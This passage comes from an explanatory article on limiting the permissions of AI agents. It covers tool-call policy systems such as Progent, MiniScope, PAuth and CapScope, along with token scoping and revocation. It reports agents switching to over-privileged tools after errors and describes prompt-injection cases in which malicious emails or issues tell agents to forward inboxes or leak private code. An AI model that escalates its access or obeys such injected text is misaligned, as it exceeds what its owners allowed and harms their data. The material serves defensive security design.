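| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. Without labels or the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B tried to publish an article with one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With only labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors and then used the same powerful tool. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

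Claude scored low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, not because it kept using powerful tools. The study counts stopping as an incomplete task, but many owners would prefer it to an agent that uses powerful tools to finish. Qwen3.5-397B's completion rate by any route also fell, from 96.0% to 90.4%, when it was given labels and the instruction.

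The engineer should add both to her agent, since they add almost no overhead. Even with both, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Models also follow incorrect labels. When the researchers replaced 30% of the cost values with random numbers, the labels kept most of their effect on the two models tested. The provider of a malicious tool could therefore label it harmless, so the labels have to come from someone the company trusts, and something outside the model has to be able to block tool calls.

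### Checking every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a policy, a list of rules about tools and the values the agent passes to them. One rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

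A language model writes the policy and updates it as the agent works. In their main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is in a to-do email from Alice:

1. From the request, the language model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The language model proposes a wider policy, which takes effect only after approval.
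3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The language model proposes allowing messages to that name only, and Progent applies this narrower policy automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a malicious instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

Progent lets a new policy take effect automatically only if the current policy already allows every call the new one would. It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the current one wouldn't. If there is one, the change needs approval, even if the new policy also removes many other permissions. A malicious email might lead the language model to propose a wider policy, but the change would still need approval because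 the solver's check doesn't rely on the model's judgment.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of tests that includes banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that agents did their tasks about as well as before. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards.

In those tests, Progent approved every wider policy automatically, to represent a careless user. Few attacks succeeded anyway, which is encouraging. But because nothing was refused, the results mostly measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies, and are much weaker evidence for the guarantee that access can't grow without approval. The policy written before the agent started work was enough by itself to reduce successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

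Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could plausibly read each request. A full day of programming might produce many more requests. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task requires, or one carried out through the agent's written answers. It wouldn't have caught the agent's wrong diagnosis of the failed release.

### Finding the smallest set of permissions

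Shi and colleagues let a language model write the rules, but Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object in *MiniScope* that relying on a language model to confine an agent lacks rigorous guarantees. They also think writing policies by hand takes too much security expertise. MiniScope instead uses the permissions, called scopes, that services already offer through OAuth. Some scopes contain others. For example, permission to manage a calendar normally includes permission to read it. MiniScope reconstructs this hierarchy and looks for the least access that covers the task.

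It makes the final choice with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose answers must be whole numbers. In the simplest version, each scope s has a weight c, which is higher for more powerful scopes, and a variable x, which is 1 if the agent gets the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimises the total of c × x while ensuring that every call the task needs falls within at least one chosen scope.

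*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether there is only one best set of permissions. An agent might be able to do a job with either read access to every repository in the company or read and write access to just one. Neither option contains the other, so "least privilege" doesn't determine which is smaller. Somebody has to decide whether a leak or an unwanted change would be worse, and MiniScope's costs encode that decision.

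AgenTRIM addresses over-privileged choices more directly by limiting which tools the agent can see at each step. An agent that is reading an issue might not see the tool for merging pull requests, so it can't turn to that tool after an error. This works only if the tool is the agent's only way to take the action. An agent that can run commands on a laptop and find a GitHub token could merge the pull request without the tool, so removing the token is safer than hiding the tool.

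A scope that covers only one kind of action can still be too broad. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. An ordinary OAuth scope would let the agent make any transfer, including one of $5,000 to somebody else. With PAuth, submitting the request authorises only the operations it implies, so the permission includes the payee and the amount.

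*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that no finer set of scopes can solve this problem, because a service has to define its scopes before it knows what anyone will ask for. The right values may also depend on another service, as when a user asks the agent to pay the amount on the latest invoice. The paper's alternative, PAuth, derives "natural-language slices" from the request and enforces them with cryptographically signed "envelopes". This is much more precise than GitHub's permissions, but the services that receive the agent's requests would have to support it. The engineer could use something like Progent, by contrast, without waiting for GitHub to change.

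### Putting a price on access

Under elastic least privilege, the borrowing arrangement that Parkinson and colleagues proposed, the agent also pays for each extra permission for as long as it holds it. It can see the price of each option before it chooses. The total price per minute is:

s × the sum of (h × w) for every borrowed permission

Here w is the permission's power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking for more. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a combination the company has forbidden, such as all three parts of the Rule of Two. For that rule, s is 1.5 when the session involves one part and 3 when it involves two, and the system always refuses the third.

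In their worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has a budget of 600 units, which refills at five units a minute. The agent already reads issues that strangers write, so s is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second part of the forbidden combination, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes, writes for six at a slightly higher rate, and gives both permissions back, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

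The agent then reads a malicious issue containing instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. It gets temporary access to eight private repositories, but a ninth would exceed its limit. The system blocks the agent from opening a public pull request because the session has already combined text from strangers with private data. It blocks another attempt after the agent loses access to the private repositories, because the agent's context may still contain that data.

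All these numbers come from a short simulation with values chosen to illustrate the idea. The October experiment showed agents the costs but gave them no budget, and the costs mostly delayed their use of powerful tools. Whether agents would economise if they had a budget is still unknown. The engineer's company should copy the forbidden combinations and automatic expiry first, because the program that issues credentials enforces them whether or not agents economise.

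### When the derived limits are wrong

The main objection to fitting permissions to a request is that people write vague requests. If the engineer asks her agent to "get the release working", a language model setting the permissions could reasonably conclude that the agent needs to push to deploy. An attacker can make this worse if the model reads malicious text before deciding what to allow.

One way to narrow an agent's access is to set the limits before the agent has read anything suspicious. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts what a task will need and uses the prediction to set maximum permissions for the whole task. CapScope does this without access to repository files or tool output, so malicious text in the repository can't raise the maximum. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent's permissions have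 to fall within the same maximum. CapScope could still set the maximum too high if the engineer's request is vague.

The stronger answer is a fixed outer limit that no request can widen. Progent lets companies write permanent rules by hand that a policy written by a language model can't override. Parkinson and colleagues have an agent's owner set the most access it can borrow, and Noyan proposes a ceiling for each role. For the engineer's agent, a permanent rule should forbid pushing to deploy, however a model interprets "get the release working". She should be careful with permanent rules that allow actions, because Progent applies them to every task, including tasks that don't need them.

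An outer limit has to allow all of the agent's legitimate work, so it can't replace narrower limits for each task. If the agent sometimes needs to push to notes, the outer limit will allow it to push there whenever it follows a malicious instruction. The limit also works only if the agent can't get around it. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption, because tools may hold credentials that the issuing program doesn't know about. The stray token at PocketOS would also have been outside such a limit.

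### What the tests leave out

Attack rates and completed tasks are fairly easy to measure, but they don't capture some of a policy's drawbacks. One is false denials, where the policy blocks something the task needed. The agent may still finish by a slower route or with its owner's help, so the task counts as complete despite the lost time. A useful test would measure how often false denials happen and how long they take to fix.

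It is also unclear how much of a burden approving requests places on people. Progent's 6% figure counts policy updates but doesn't measure the time people spend on them or the mistakes they make. Parkinson and colleagues list how often owners would approve malicious requests, and how long each decision would take, as open questions.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unsolved problems. One is enforcing limits while an agent is running. The other is "aggregation bounds", or limits on what many permitted actions can add up to. The engineer may be happy for her agent to read any single file in the library repository but not to copy the whole repository into a chat service one file at a time. Checking each call separately may not catch this copying.

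### Updating one dependency in library

Suppose the engineer asks her agent to update a dependency, an outside package that library uses, to its newest version. The agent's machine user has the write role in library, which allows far more than this job requires:

| What the write role allows | Does this task need it? |
|---|---|
| Read files | Yes, to see how library uses the package |
| Push to branches | No, because library's rules block the agent from pushing changes to package lists |
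| Open, approve and merge pull requests | No, the engineer can open the pull request |
| Run workflows and change their secrets | No, the tests start when she opens it |
| Publish releases and packages | No |
| Close issues and delete comments | No |

Only read access is left, and the company has already built the program that issues short-lived tokens, so the agent doesn't need the machine user at all. The program uses the reader app to request a one-hour token from GitHub that can only read files in the library repository.

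The agent downloads `library`, changes the version number in its own copy and fixes any code that the new version breaks. Then it gives the engineer a patch. She reads it, pushes it to a branch and opens a pull request. The package list is one of `library`'s sensitive files, so two other maintainers have to approve the change.

The agent also has to run the tests, which means running a stranger's code. A malicious package could look for credentials on the laptop, so the tests should run in a sandbox that can download packages but contains no tokens, not even the agent's own. If a download fails, the agent should retry it or report the error. The engineer can put this in the agent's instructions, but keeping tokens out of the sandbox protects her even if the agent ignores them.

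Suppose a test then fails on GitHub and the agent asks to read the workflow's log, which its token doesn't cover. The engineer can approve access for an hour if the reader app has that permission, or paste the log into the conversation herself. A request to push to deploy should be refused automatically, without reaching her, because the outer limit forbids it.

This arrangement takes some of the engineer's time, so if a library needs a new package version every week, the company may want the agent to push the change itself. The company should move package lists into a separate push ruleset and let the agent bypass only that one, because bypassing the existing ruleset would also let the agent change workflow files. The agent would need a token that can push, but it could still push only to its own branches, and two maintainers would still have to approve the change.

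### Owners, reviews and revocation

A token that lasts an hour expires on its own, but the app, machine user or AWS role behind it can last for years, so each of these needs a named owner. In the 1Password survey, 5% of respondents said the agent is accountable when it causes harm. 1Password's Jason Meller told Help Net Security that accountability should belong to whoever authorised the agent's access. That rule is sensible because the same person can also revoke the access. The company should record the owner's name, what the access is for and who takes over if the owner leaves.

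The owner also needs a warning before a long-lived credential expires, such as an email two weeks ahead. One administrator in the survey described a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential. Nobody knew until things broke, and the company had almost no logs to help find the cause. A warning would be a better solution than credentials that never expire, which people may be tempted to create after an outage like that.

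Each grant should also have a scheduled review, perhaps every three months. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a system that uses the log to propose removing permissions an agent hasn't used for some time and adding those it keeps borrowing to its normal access. A person has to decide, and should look at the agent's total access as well as each proposal, because a series of reasonable additions can leave an agent with far too much access.

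Logs show what access an agent used, which may be more than it needed. An agent that uses an administrator's tool after every error, for example, will appear to need that tool. The reviewer should pick a few of the tasks and check whether the agent could have done them with less access.

Finally, the owner should test that she can cut the agent off. Parkinson and colleagues note that revocation isn't instant, because services may keep a copy of an old token's permissions and finish requests that have already started. She can have the agent read a harmless file in library every ten seconds, ask an administrator to suspend the reader app, and time how long the agent can keep reading. She should repeat the test with the agent's AWS role, since stopping the agent from starting new sessions doesn't end one that is already running. She should also check that her own access still works. If the agent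 can still read library after its last token should have expired, it has another credential, which she needs to find.
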